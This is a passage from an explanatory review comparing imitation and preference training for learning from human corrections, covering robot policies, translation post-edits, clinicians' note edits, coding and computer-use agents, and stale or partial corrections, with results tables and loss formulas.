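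The team used the vision-language-action model π0.5 on seven tasks. For each task, every method started from the same policy, had access to the same data and trained for 10,000 steps. The team then tested each method in 1,400 new trials.

| Training | Average success |
|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 82.1% |
| RECAP | 76.5% |
| FlowPRO | 71.9% |
| Starting policy | 67.3% |
| DPO plus cloning | 63.1% |

RECAP learns to predict how well a task will turn out and trains the policy to favour actions that improve the predicted outcome. FlowPRO is a preference method for flow-matching policies that adds a penalty to limit how much the policy can change the scores of preferred and rejected actions. Both preference methods form pairs from failed and corrected motions.

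With this many trials, the margin of error on the 10-point gap between HG-DAgger and FlowPRO is only about 3 points. HG-DAgger was best on five of the seven tasks, and each of the two preference methods was best on one.

The set-up favours copying in one important respect, because the planner knows exactly where every object is and the platform keeps only recoveries that succeed. Copying these recoveries is nearly always right, which is not true of hurried or clumsy human corrections. The test also changed slightly more than the objective, since HG-DAgger trained on the planner's actual movements, while the preference methods synthesised their preferred movements from the recorded ones.

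FlowPRO looked much stronger in its developers' own tests. *FlowPRO* (2026) reports a higher success rate than four other methods on four long tasks with a real two-armed robot. When the robot went wrong, a person stopped it, moved it back to an earlier state and showed it a better way to continue.

The developers also collected corrections differently. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026), which uses the same method, describes FlowPRO as working in rounds, with a person correcting the latest policy in each one. SimPT gave FlowPRO a single batch of corrections to the starting policy. This may have hurt FlowPRO's results, since Shaikh and colleagues found that their language-model method lost much of its advantage when all the rejected responses came from the start of training. The human corrections could also explain the difference, because the two studies differed in both the corrector and the number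 of rounds.

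## Which reading works better when people correct language models?

With text, the best results have come from using both readings in sequence. In the clearest test, a model did best when it first copied translators' corrections and then learned to rank them above the machine's versions. Text allows a fairer test than robotics because researchers can easily train every model on the same stored corrections and change only the training method.

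### Post-edited translations

Berger and colleagues trained a multilingual model called Tower-Base on two sets of post-edits. The English–German set had 7,000 examples from Wikipedia, and the larger English–Russian set came from Microsoft Office. The German corrections were heavier, with post-edits in the test data differing from the machine's translations by about 36 edits per 100 words in German and 17 in Russian.

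The researchers tried cloning the post-edits, preference training with IPO, and a combined loss that adds a cloning term to IPO. They also tried cloning first, then switching to either of the other two methods. The table gives scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations on a scale up to 100.

| Training | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 | 65.1 |
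| Cloning | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| Preference | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| Both at once | 97.5 | 93.7 |
| Cloning, then preference | 97.5 | 94.4 |
| Cloning, then both at once | 97.6 | 94.8 |

Preference training alone, in which the model learns which of two translations is better, failed in Russian because Tower-Base could not yet do the task. It often translated its instructions into Russian and ignored the text it was supposed to translate. Cloning fixed this by training the model to copy thousands of translations. In German, where the model could already translate competently, preference training did at least as well as cloning. In the simulated driving experiments, a preference loss also failed on its own when the policy had no earlier training.

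After the model had learned to imitate the post-edits, preference training raised its XCOMET score by about half a point in German and about one point in Russian, small but statistically significant gains. The two-stage models also outscored the translators' own post-edits, but the metric may have inflated their scores, since the researchers used a smaller version of XCOMET to decide when to stop training. A separate metric, MetricX, gave broadly the same ranking, but no people rated the translations.

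The post-editors corrected translations from other translation systems, not from Tower-Base. In the user edits that Misra and colleagues study, the model that learns from an edit also wrote the draft. Preference training might help more in that case, because the rejected text would contain the model's own mistakes.

### Why copying a correction also favours the original

Cloning a correction can also make the original more likely, just as preference training can make both less likely. Berger and colleagues found this effect in both languages, although the uncorrected translations were not in the training data. In Russian, the probability of the uncorrected translations rose more than that of the post-edits.

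They measured the effect with the average log-probability per token. The gap is the post-edit's figure minus the machine translation's, so a larger gap means the model favours the corrected version more strongly. The last two columns show how often the post-edit was more likely under the model. All figures come from the test data and exclude translations that needed no change.

| Training | Gap, German | Gap, Russian | Post-edit more likely, German | Post-edit more likely, Russian |
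|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.049 | 0.161 | 58% | 59% |
| Cloning | 0.073 | 0.133 | 62% | 57% |
| Preference | 0.134 | 0.217 | 68% | 62% |
| Both at once | 0.124 | 0.240 | 68% | 62% |
| Cloning, then preference | 0.157 | 0.263 | 70% | 63% |
| Cloning, then both at once | 0.150 | 0.419 | 69% | 68% |

These small gaps add up over a sentence. If both versions have 30 tokens, a gap of 0.049 makes the post-edit about 4 times as likely as the machine's version. A gap of 0.073 makes it 9 times as likely, and a gap of 0.157 about 110 times.

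A wide gap in likelihood between the post-edit and the machine's version does not guarantee good translations. In Russian, preference training alone produced a wider gap than cloning but far worse output. In German, it also made both versions less likely than before, as Razin and colleagues' work on likelihood displacement would predict. The models with the best scores had learned both to produce text like the post-edits and to favor the post-edits over the machine's versions. Even those models assigned the machine's version a higher likelihood in about three pairs out of ten.

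### Clinicians' edits to medical notes

An earlier comparison, *Improving Summarization with Human Edits* (Yao, Schloss and Selvaraj, 2023), found the same side effect of cloning. It used software that drafts medical notes from recorded doctor-patient conversations. Doctors and scribes corrected the drafts as part of their normal work, with no special instructions. The training set had 1,279 short passages from 70 notes, and the edits changed only about 6 per cent of the tokens on average.

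With edits this light, DPO raises and lowers the probability of mostly the same words. Yao and colleagues designed a token-level method, SALT, to avoid this. It lines up the two versions and sorts their words into those the person kept, added and deleted. Suppose the draft reads "patient takes one aspirin daily" and the clinician changes it to "patient doesn't want to take aspirin". The person kept "patient" and "aspirin", deleted "takes", "one" and "daily", and added the rest. With p as the model's probability for each word, and leaving out the weights on each part, the loss is

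loss = sum of −log p over kept and added words + sum of −log(1 − p) over deleted words

The first sum is ordinary cloning. The second lowers the probability of only the text the clinician removed, so SALT learns from the mistakes in the original without treating all of it as bad.

The researchers compared the methods using GPT-2, a very small model by current standards. ROUGE and METEOR measure how closely the model's notes match the wording of the edited notes. The last column gives the share of test pairs in which training raised the edited version's probability by more than the draft's.

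| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | METEOR | Training favoured the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 38.1 | 20.3 | 29.2 | 36.8% |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.1 | 48.4% |
| DPO, β = 0.5 | 37.2 | 19.1 | 29.1 | 53.2% |
| SALT | 39.4 | 21.5 | 32.0 | 59.1% |

Yao and colleagues describe DPO as better than cloning, but at its better setting it scores higher only on ROUGE-2 and METEOR, and slightly lower on ROUGE-1. SALT beats both on every measure. These scores may understate DPO's quality. Berger and colleagues found that preference training lowered word-matching scores like these for translations without any visible loss of quality, so they switched to neural metrics.

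The last column is more informative. When the model cloned the clinicians' edits, the edited version gained more than the draft in only slightly over a third of pairs. Together with the translation results, this suggests that cloning separates the two versions least when the edits are light. Cloning widened the gap for the heavily edited German translations, but narrowed it for the lightly edited Russian ones and usually favoured the draft in the medical notes. The Russian result has another possible cause, since a model that is just learning to translate will assign a higher probability to every translation.

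Cloning the edits also made the model worse at its original task. On an older set of notes, the ROUGE-1 score of a T5 model fell from 36.1 to 34.3 after cloning and to 34.8 after SALT. Mixing in some of the older data and applying SALT to it too raised the score to 36.3.

A follow-up, *SYNFAC-EDIT* (Mishra, Yao and colleagues, 2024), used artificial edits because privacy rules make real ones hard to obtain. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 edited summaries written for patients leaving hospital. In one version, they inserted errors into good summaries, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was trained to prefer the good summary to the damaged one. Two medical students judged the factual accuracy of Llama 2's summaries. When the edits came from GPT-4, the students preferred DPO's summaries to cloning's in 60 per cent of comparisons, and SALT's to cloning's in 74 per cent.

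In the other version, which was closer to real correction, the GPT models improved a weaker model's summaries. Training on these corrections helped GPT-2, but it left Llama 2 clearly worse than cloning the reference summaries alone did. Mishra and colleagues suspect that Llama 2 could learn little from the weak model's mistakes because they were too simple. The corrections may also have been poor. In a sample of ten examples, a doctor and two medical students preferred GPT-4's corrected summaries to the originals only 27 per cent of the time. No condition cloned the corrected summaries, so this part of the study does not compare the two readings.

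### Marking the faults and leaving the repair to the model

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people pointed out the faults in the model's text, and the model rewrote it.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Four annotators highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, then ticked reasons from a list, such as wordiness or a factual error. On average, they marked 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per answer. Llama then fixed the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right, writing out the whole answer after each fix.

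An answer with four disliked passages thus produces a chain of five versions, and pairing each version with the one before it gives four preference pairs. Across 277 answers, this produced 1,303 stepwise pairs, while each of the other ways of forming pairs produced 277. The table gives Elo ratings, which summarise the results of head-to-head comparisons.

| Training | Pairs | Rating from people | Rating from an automatic judge |
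|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1383 | 1355 |
| Cloning the final rewrites | None | 1377 | 1353 |
| Two separate answers, ranked by a person | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and final rewrite | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Sample of the stepwise pairs | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise pairs | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

Cloning the final rewrites made no difference. Preference training on the original paired with the final rewrite then added 235 points, equivalent to winning about 79 per cent of comparisons against the cloned model. But all the models trained on rewrites started from this cloned model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the cloning was needed.

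This result is limited evidence against the demonstration reading because the rewrites were unusual demonstrations. There were only 277 of them, and Llama wrote them itself, so they contained little that it could not already produce. Post-edits by professional translators gave Tower-Base much more to copy.

Training on a sample of 277 stepwise pairs worked almost as well as training on all 1,303, and the ratings show no clear difference between either set and the pairs that used the final rewrite. Training on first edits alone did worse, clearly so according to the automatic judge. Those pairs corrected only the earliest fault in an answer, whereas the sampled stepwise pairs covered faults throughout.

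All the versions based on rewrites beat training on ranked answers, but the comparison is not quite fair because the model trained on ranked answers used a different loss and did not start from the cloned model. The different starting point probably matters little, since cloning alone achieved nothing. Marking passages also took little extra time. Annotating a pair of answers this way took 455 seconds on average, compared with 419 seconds for only choosing the better one.

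CH-Wang and colleagues tried several losses for each kind of pair and kept whichever did best on separate validation data. APO-down did best for every kind of rewrite. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed this loss for models that already write better than the preferred examples, so the rewrites may have been useful for showing Llama what to avoid even though they were not worth copying. Ordinary DPO sometimes made the model collapse when trained on the stepwise pairs, in which the two texts differ very little.

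### Corrections to coding and computer-use agents

Agents that write software or operate a computer take many steps before they finish, and people correct them along the way. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 per cent of turns and pushed back on its work in another 45.7 per cent, for example by correcting it or reporting a failure.

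No published experiment appears to have trained a coding or computer-use agent on the same human corrections both as demonstrations and as preferences. The closest is *UI-TARS* (2025), which describes an agent that works from screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. Annotators reviewed its recorded attempts, found the step where it went wrong and wrote the right action for that step. They also wrote the right action for the next step, to recover from the mistake. If the agent closed a web page when it should have bookmarked it, the first label is to click the bookmark button and the second is to reopen the page.

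Each label gives a preference pair in which both actions start from the same screen. The developers first trained the model to imitate the corrected actions, along with much other data, then trained it on the pairs with DPO. OSWorld is a benchmark of 369 computer tasks. The table shows the percentage that each model completed within 15 steps.

| Model size | After cloning | After cloning, then DPO |
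|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 17.7 | 18.7 |
| 72 billion parameters | 18.8 | 22.7 |

The gain is about 14 tasks for the larger model and about 4 for the smaller one, which could easily be chance. As with the text rewrites, nobody tested DPO without cloning first. The DPO stage also gave the models extra training, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the rejected actions.

An average over tasks may also hide where corrections help. *GUITAR* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) grouped screens by their role in a task and found that 20 per cent of the groups accounted for 60 per cent of agents' failures. A method could fix the failures in several of these high-failure groups and barely change the overall score.

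The agent's successor learned from corrections as demonstrations, through a procedure close to DAgger. According to the *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025), annotators watched the latest model work and, at each step, either accepted one of its proposed actions or supplied a better one. The developers then used the results for supervised fine-tuning.

Research on coding agents has also returned to DAgger, but generally with a stronger model as the expert. *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) builds training runs partly from the student model's own steps and partly from an expert model's. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), DAgger-style training brought an 8-billion-parameter model to 29.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. That was 3.6 points above the best alternative method. These results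 support collecting corrections in situations the student reaches by itself, but they don't show whether the student should copy the corrections or rank them.

*Agentic-DPO* (2026) uses pairs instead, ranking an expert's action above the student's at the same step. It clones the expert's actions first and keeps a cloning term throughout. It also addresses a problem specific to agents, which write their actions as text. If the expert formats commands differently from the student, DPO may teach the format instead of the decision. The method therefore shows each pair in varying formats, with both actions in the same format each time.

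### Corrections that arrive as messages

Users often tell an agent what is wrong instead of fixing it themselves. A message such as "these shoes are too expensive" rejects the agent's suggestion but doesn't include an alternative to copy or to rank above it.

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) gets round this with a teacher model that sees the user's complaint as well as the original conversation. The teacher does not write a new answer. It goes through the student's answer and works out, at each token, how likely it would have been to write each possible next token. Training then brings the student closer to the teacher:

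loss = average over tokens of KL(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

KL is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. A teacher with the complaint in its input should give the name of the expensive shoes a low probability, and the student learns to do the same without the complaint in its own input. The method resembles DAgger, except that the expert is a model given the user's feedback.

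*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) extracts two signals from users' replies and combines them in a single training objective. One is a judgement of whether the agent's last action was good, which most replies provide. The other is advice on what the agent should have done, which is rarer but gives guidance on individual tokens. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes turning interventions into reusable skills that a coding agent can use in later tasks.

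### When the user changes the files or the request

Reading a correction as a preference requires two behaviours from the same starting point. UI-TARS has both because the annotator replaces a single action on a single screen. In ordinary use, people often change the starting point. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Touch* that users changed the project's files in 59 per cent of the sessions in a released version of SWE-chat.

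Suppose an agent is adding a payment page and, at step 40, the user rewrites one of its functions. The agent then finishes the project in another 60 steps. Its original behaviour could mean the function before the user's edit, but that may have been a rough version that the agent would have improved. It could also mean the finished project the agent would have produced without help, which nobody has seen. Comparing that project with the actual one would also credit the user's edit with everything the agent did in the last 60 steps.

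One advantage of software over a robot is that a developer can restore the files as they were at step 40 and let the agent continue without the edit. This produces a proper alternative from the same starting point, much as SimPT does by rewinding its simulated robots. However, it requires a second run, and because the agent may behave differently each time, a single rerun shows only one of the things it might have done.

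A correction is harder to use as a demonstration when it records only the result of the person's work. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) treats an intervention as an unbroken run of steps under human control, and on a website the agent could copy those steps. But a programmer who rewrites a function in an editor leaves only the new code, with no record of the files they read or the tests they ran, so a learner can copy the function but not how the programmer arrived at it.

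People often reject a model's work without replacing it. Baumann and colleagues found that about 59 per cent of the code agents wrote ended up in the version that users saved. The largest share of the rest was code that users left out, and they overwrote the agent's code with their own much less often. Leaving code out shows that the user did not want it, but it may not show what they wanted instead.

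User edits can also be wrong. Tan and colleagues inserted plausible but faulty edits while agents were fixing bugs, with a message attributing each edit to the user. This reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. The drop was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. The faulty code was still present in 63 per cent of the failed runs. They did not train any models on the edits, but a model trained as if every user edit were correct would learn to defer to users in the same way.

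Corrections are even harder to interpret when the request may have changed. Suppose a user asks for a way to export their data, the agent produces a spreadsheet, and the user replies that they want a JSON file. The spreadsheet was a mistake if they wanted JSON all along, but if they changed their mind, it was a good answer to the original request, and marking it as worse would teach the agent a preference the user did not have at the time. Baumann and colleagues used a language model to sort sessions by the user's behaviour. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps the same goal and corrects the details. Users who changed their goals accounted for 4.6 per cent of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8 per cent of the others.

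Some users fall between these two types because they had no settled wish until they saw the result. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions, in which developers rarely specified a task fully at the start and refined their requests as they went. A learner could add the later message to the prompt for both versions. The comparison would then be valid, because JSON is the better answer to the full request. But the agent would learn only to follow detailed instructions, not what to do when a request leaves the format open. It could ask the user, but Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely do.

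## What happens when the correction is partial, flawed or out of date?

A correction can improve on the original without being good enough to copy. A hurried user's edit may leave an email stiff, and a translator's repair of an old system's sentence may be worse than what a newer system writes unaided. Cloning teaches the model those faults. Preference training can push the model beyond the correction, but it can also push it too far or in the wrong direction.

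### A user whose edits lead towards the best response

Misra and colleagues describe a user by the probability q(y′ | y) of turning a draft y into an edited version y′. Leaving the draft alone counts as an edit from y to itself. They make two assumptions that connect these edits to what the user wants. The first is the *balance equation*:

q(y′ | y) / q(y | y′) = π*(y′) / π*(y)

Here π* is the best policy, which keeps expected editing low without moving far from the reference policy. If π* writes a friendly version of an email four times as often as a stiff one, the user is four times as likely to turn the stiff version into the friendly one as to do the reverse. The equation implies that pairs of drafts and edits fit the Bradley–Terry model, with a higher reward for text that needs less editing. This justifies using DPO on edits, even though the user wrote one of the two responses.

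The second assumption is that, whatever the draft, the user has at least a probability γ of producing the single best response. (This γ is unrelated to the discount factor in reinforcement learning.) Together the assumptions give a *contraction lemma*:

distance(edited texts, π*) ≤ (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, π*)

The distance is total variation, which is 0 when two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 when they have no texts in common. If the drafts start at a distance of 0.8 and γ is 0.3, the edited texts are at most 0.56 away from the best policy. If γ is 0.05, the limit is 0.76, so one round of editing may achieve very little.

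The second assumption is hard to satisfy when people make only local corrections, because they may never get from a poor draft to the best response. With γ = 0, the lemma implies only that editing does not increase the distance.

### What each way of learning can guarantee

A model that clones the edits learns to write like the edited texts, so it keeps whatever distance remains between them and the best policy. Misra and colleagues' bound on its shortfall is roughly

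shortfall ≤ ε + constant × (1 − γ) × distance(drafts, π*)

More data can shrink ε, with the number of edits needed growing as 1/ε², but it cannot shrink the second term.

DPO's bound has no such term. With enough edits, the shortfall can be made arbitrarily small, even if each edit is only a slight improvement. The number of edits needed to reduce the shortfall to ε is proportional to C/ε², where C measures how well the pairs in the data cover the comparisons the policy might need. If no user ever turned a paragraph into bullet points, the edits can't show whether bullet points would be better, and C is large. The number needed also grows quickly as training moves the policy away from the reference policy.

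The third option is to treat the amount of editing as a cost. The learner fits a model that predicts how many changes a draft will need, then uses reinforcement learning to write drafts with a low predicted cost. In the theoretical version, it uses the highest prediction from any cost model that fits the data reasonably well, so that it doesn't favour drafts it has little data on. This method needs a simple cost function and some drafts that already resemble good responses.

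Unlike preference pairs, edit distance makes use of drafts that nobody changed, by giving them a score of zero. However, it measures how much text changed, not how much the change mattered. A user may change one word to correct a wrong date but delete fifty to cut a harmless paragraph. If users overlook different faults each time, worse drafts still have higher edit distances on average, but a fault that everyone overlooks adds nothing to the score. Similarly, RLIF penalises a robot only when someone takes over, so it doesn't penalise faults that everyone overlooks.

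Cloning leaves some error, but if the model goes back into use and people edit its new drafts, each further round of cloning can reduce the distance again. Misra and colleagues prove that if each round collects more edits than the last, total regret grows no faster than √T, apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore errors from limited data, halving the distance takes two rounds at γ = 0.3 and 14 at γ = 0.05. This method resembles DAgger and requires fresh corrections of every new model.

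### Strong and weak users

Misra and colleagues tested cloning and DPO on emails and summaries, using the language model Qwen3-32B to simulate the user. The user had hidden preferences, such as wanting a summary in bullet points or with emojis, that depended on the type of source article. A *strong user* edited for all the relevant preferences every time, while a *weak user* edited for only some of them, chosen at random. The same ideal text would satisfy both, so only the completeness of their edits differed.

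Llama 3.1 8B wrote the drafts, and each type of user made 20,000 edits to summaries and 10,000 to emails. The researchers then tested each trained model on 200 new requests, always with the strong user. The table shows the average edit cost (word-level changes divided by draft length), where lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
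|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Cloning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| DPO plus cloning | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Some of these results fit the theory. On summaries, cloning helped a lot when the edits were complete and hardly at all when they were partial. With weak users, DPO did better than cloning on both tasks, and its results on emails were the same whichever user supplied the edits.

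The theory does not explain why DPO made summaries worse than no training when trained on the strong user's edits, which were better. It also gives no reason to expect DPO to beat cloning on emails even with complete edits.

The model's ability at a task before training may explain more than the type of user. Before training, the model wrote summaries that the user almost completely rewrote and emails that needed about half as much editing. Similarly, preference training alone failed for Berger and colleagues' translation model in the language where it could not yet do the task. Two tasks are too few to establish this, but low initial ability would also explain why adding a cloning term helped so much on summaries.

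Models trained with DPO, alone or with a cloning term, also tended to repeat themselves until they ran out of space. The researchers cut off each response, whatever the method, once it began repeating 200 consecutive characters. Any remaining repetition can't fully explain DPO's score of 1.08. A score above 1 is possible only when the final text is longer than the draft, so at least some of DPO's summaries must have been too short for the user.

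### Two ways to combine the methods

Misra and colleagues add a cloning term, with a weight λ, to the DPO loss, a method they call *early ensembling*. This gave by far the best summaries, but with weak users' emails it lost all of DPO's gain. Copying incomplete edits could explain that loss, although the same cloning term helped with weak users' summaries. The researchers may also have chosen λ poorly. They selected each method's settings by the probability the model assigned to a held-out set of edits, and a model that predicts a weak user's edits well may only have learned to stop where that user stopped.

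*Late ensembling* postpones the decision until the system is in use. The designer trains three models, one with each loss, and an algorithm tries them on real requests. After t requests, it uses the model with the lowest value of

average edit cost so far − α × √(log t / number of times used)

The second term favours models that the system has tried only a few times, so an unlucky start doesn't rule one out for good. As evidence accumulates, the system increasingly uses the model whose drafts need the least editing.

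Late ensembling is a hedge against picking the wrong method. In its worst setting, it averaged 0.159 behind the best method, compared with 0.161 for early ensembling, 0.577 for cloning and 0.870 for DPO. Its advantage over early ensembling is negligible. On emails with strong users, its average was worse than that of every model it chose from, though results varied widely between its three runs.

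The pattern was similar when the researchers replaced the test user with a different language model, Llama 3.3 70B. DPO trained on strong users' summaries again did worse than no training, with a cost of 0.97 against 0.85. But on weak users' summaries, DPO no longer beat cloning, with costs of 0.78 for DPO and 0.77 for cloning. No people took part in any of these tests, and the researchers did not try the version that learns from edit costs.

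### When the corrections belong to an older model

Companies replace their models faster than they can pay people to correct the new ones. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in Amazon's translation service, where the available post-edits corrected an earlier generation of systems. They call such data *stale* when a substantial share of the post-edits are better than the new model's output in a few respects but worse in most. For example, a post-edit might follow the company's style guide more closely but read less naturally.

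Part of the reason is that people repair the text in front of them instead of translating from scratch. Across 24,220 English–Hindi segments, turning the old system's translation into the post-edit took an average of 43 edits per 100 words, against 52 for the new model's. The post-edit was closer to the old translation in 55.3 per cent of segments and closer to the new one in 23.7 per cent. This is the direction one would expect if the old wording constrained translators, though some of the difference could also come from translators who happened to share the old system's formal style.

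Cloning these post-edits would teach the new model to write like a repaired version of its predecessor. DPO could also make them more likely. StalePO instead tries to learn what the translators were correcting without imitating the result. Let L be the log-ratio from DPO, which is negative when training has made a text less likely, and let "own" be a translation the new model wrote before training. Leaving out one term, the objective is

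loss = σ(β × L(corrected)) − σ(β × [L(corrected) − L(original)]) + λ × max(0, −L(own))

It has three parts:

- **Downward pressure.** The first two terms are the APO-down loss from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues. They encourage training to lower the probability of both texts, and to lower the original's more.
- **An anchor.** The third term penalises the model if its own earlier translation becomes less likely, and is zero otherwise.
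- **A limit on each word.** The full method adds to each log-ratio a measure of how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved at every position. This is meant to keep changes local and to stop the freed probability from piling up on a few words.

A numerical example shows the downward pressure. Suppose β = 0.1 and the gap between the two log-ratios is 20. If the corrected text's log-ratio has risen to +10 and the original's has fallen to −10, the first two terms of the loss add up to −0.15. If the log-ratios have instead fallen to −10 and −30, the total is −0.61, so the loss is lower. DPO would give both cases the same loss. The drop in likelihood is intended here, though it is usually a danger in preference training.

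Dhaipule and colleagues trained the 120-billion-parameter model GPT-OSS and had 5,000 translated segments checked against seven criteria, including terminology, style, accuracy and fluency. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the checking, and professional translators checked 2,000 segments. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of English–Hindi segments that passed, compared with the untrained model.

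| Training | All seven checks | Style | Fluency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | +1.8 | +2.0 | +12.1 | +1.5 |
| DPO | −0.4 | +1.0 | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Downward pressure only | +0.6 | +2.3 | +0.2 | −1.2 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 | +1.2 | +0.9 | −0.4 |
| DPO with the limit on each word | +0.5 | +1.4 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| Downward pressure and anchor | +7.4 | +15.4 | +16.9 | −6.4 |
| StalePO | +14.9 | +20.9 | +16.5 | −5.4 |
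| StalePO, judged by translators | +13.8 | +15.9 | +37.3 | −3.5 |

None of the three parts did much on its own, but two of them together achieved half the gain. The third therefore improves the result but is not necessary, although Dhaipule and colleagues conclude that all three are.

Style improved, but accuracy fell. The style guide specified conversational Hindi, which often means writing an English word such as "enter" in Hindi script. StalePO learned this preference but sometimes simplified where it shouldn't have. The translators judged that most of the lost accuracy came from minor untranslated passages, and that mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the text, since a shop might accept it for product pages but not for safety instructions.

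The Hindi data were also unusually favourable because the researchers had used a classifier to keep only post-edits that made the language more conversational or fixed punctuation, so the data focused on the faults they wanted to remove. On unfiltered English–Turkish post-edits, StalePO gained 4.6 points with no loss of accuracy, while DPO lost 0.2 points. The Turkish dataset was smaller and the model was already better at Turkish, so filtering may not explain the whole difference, and no translators checked the Turkish results. Amazon did not allow the researchers to publish absolute pass rates, so it is hard to tell how many faulty segments remained.

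The usual automatic metrics would have led to the opposite conclusion. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 37.4 to 45.8 with cloning and fell to 36.4 with StalePO. The references were post-edits of the old system's output, so a model scored higher if it resembled those edits. Tests that score a model by its similarity to corrections will tend to favour cloning, even when the corrections are no longer worth copying.

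Dhaipule and colleagues acknowledge that StalePO would be a poor choice for corrections that are better than the model's output in every respect, because it makes the model less likely to write them. Cloning suits such corrections. If the new model's output is already better than the corrections in every respect, it can learn nothing from the pairs.

### Can two poor responses improve a better model?

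In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly that a model can learn from the difference, or delta, between two responses even if both are worse than what it already writes. Learning to prefer the better response to the worse one would then help the model, even though copying the better one would harm it. This would apply to both partial and outdated corrections.

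They tested this by taking a public preference dataset and removing every response from models about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. In a second test, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own responses to those of the smaller 3B model, so it never saw a response from a better model. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks.

| Model and data | Before training | Cloning the better response | DPO on the pairs |
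|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, pairs from weaker models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, pairs from weaker models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own responses over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |

DPO raised the score only slightly, but cloning lowered it each time. Reversing the pairs in the second test lowered the score to 63.2, so the order within each pair mattered, not just the extra training.

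A larger experiment used Tülu 3, an open model. Its developers had built its preference data with much stronger models and had GPT-4o rank the responses. Geng and colleagues replaced those data with pairs of responses from two small Qwen models, always ranking the 3-billion-parameter model's response above the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. Training on these pairs raised Tülu's average score over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, while the original data raised it to 63.0. The 3-billion-parameter model itself scored 57.5.

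### Why preference training can overshoot

An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that a model trained with DPO can learn the direction of a preference without learning where to stop. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per response. After training to imitate responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs that ranked three headings above two, it wrote 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading.

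A formula from *What Matters in Data for DPO?* helps to explain this. If the better and worse responses come independently from two sources, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is proportional to

π_ref × (probability among better responses / probability among worse responses)^(1/β)

With a user's edits, the worse responses are the model's own drafts, so they come from π_ref. At β = 1, everything cancels except a response's probability among the better responses, so DPO learns exactly the same policy as cloning. A smaller β takes the model further in the same direction.

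Suppose 60 per cent of an assistant's drafts are stiff, and 50 per cent are still stiff after users edit them. Cloning the edited drafts gives an assistant that is stiff half the time. DPO gives one that is stiff 50 per cent of the time at β = 1, 40 per cent at β = 0.5 and 2.5 per cent at β = 0.1. The same edits could come from users who all dislike stiffness but rarely bother to fix it, or from users half of whom write to lawyers and prefer a formal tone. In the first case, 2.5 per cent is what users want, and DPO has recovered a preference that was only weakly visible in their edits. In the second, 2.5 per cent is badly wrong.

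Edits depend on the drafts, although the formula assumes they don't, and this can make overshooting worse. If users sometimes make a stiff email friendly but never the reverse, only the length of training and the other data limit how friendly the model's emails become. Misra and colleagues' balance equation avoids this problem by assuming that users sometimes make the reverse edit.

### How much error the comparison can tolerate

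Geng and colleagues also prove a version of their hypothesis for a simple classifier. Picture the correct rule as a direction in space, and score each model by the cosine of the angle between its direction and the correct one, so that 1 is perfect. Two teachers label the data, and the student learns to prefer the better teacher's labels. It can improve when

(better teacher's score − worse teacher's score) × (1 − student's score²) > student's score × error overlap

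The error overlap is how much the difference between the teachers points in the same direction as the student's existing mistakes. In many dimensions, unrelated errors are nearly at right angles to each other, so the overlap is usually close to zero. The student must also stop training before it starts to learn the teachers' errors.

If the teachers score 0.5 and 0.3 and the student scores 0.8, the left-hand side is 0.072, and the student can tolerate an overlap of up to 0.09. At a student score of 0.95, the limit falls to about 0.02. A better student can therefore tolerate less error in the comparison. This suggests that a fixed set of old corrections will become less useful with each new model, although the result is for a linear classifier, which is very different from a language model.

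### Tests that disagree

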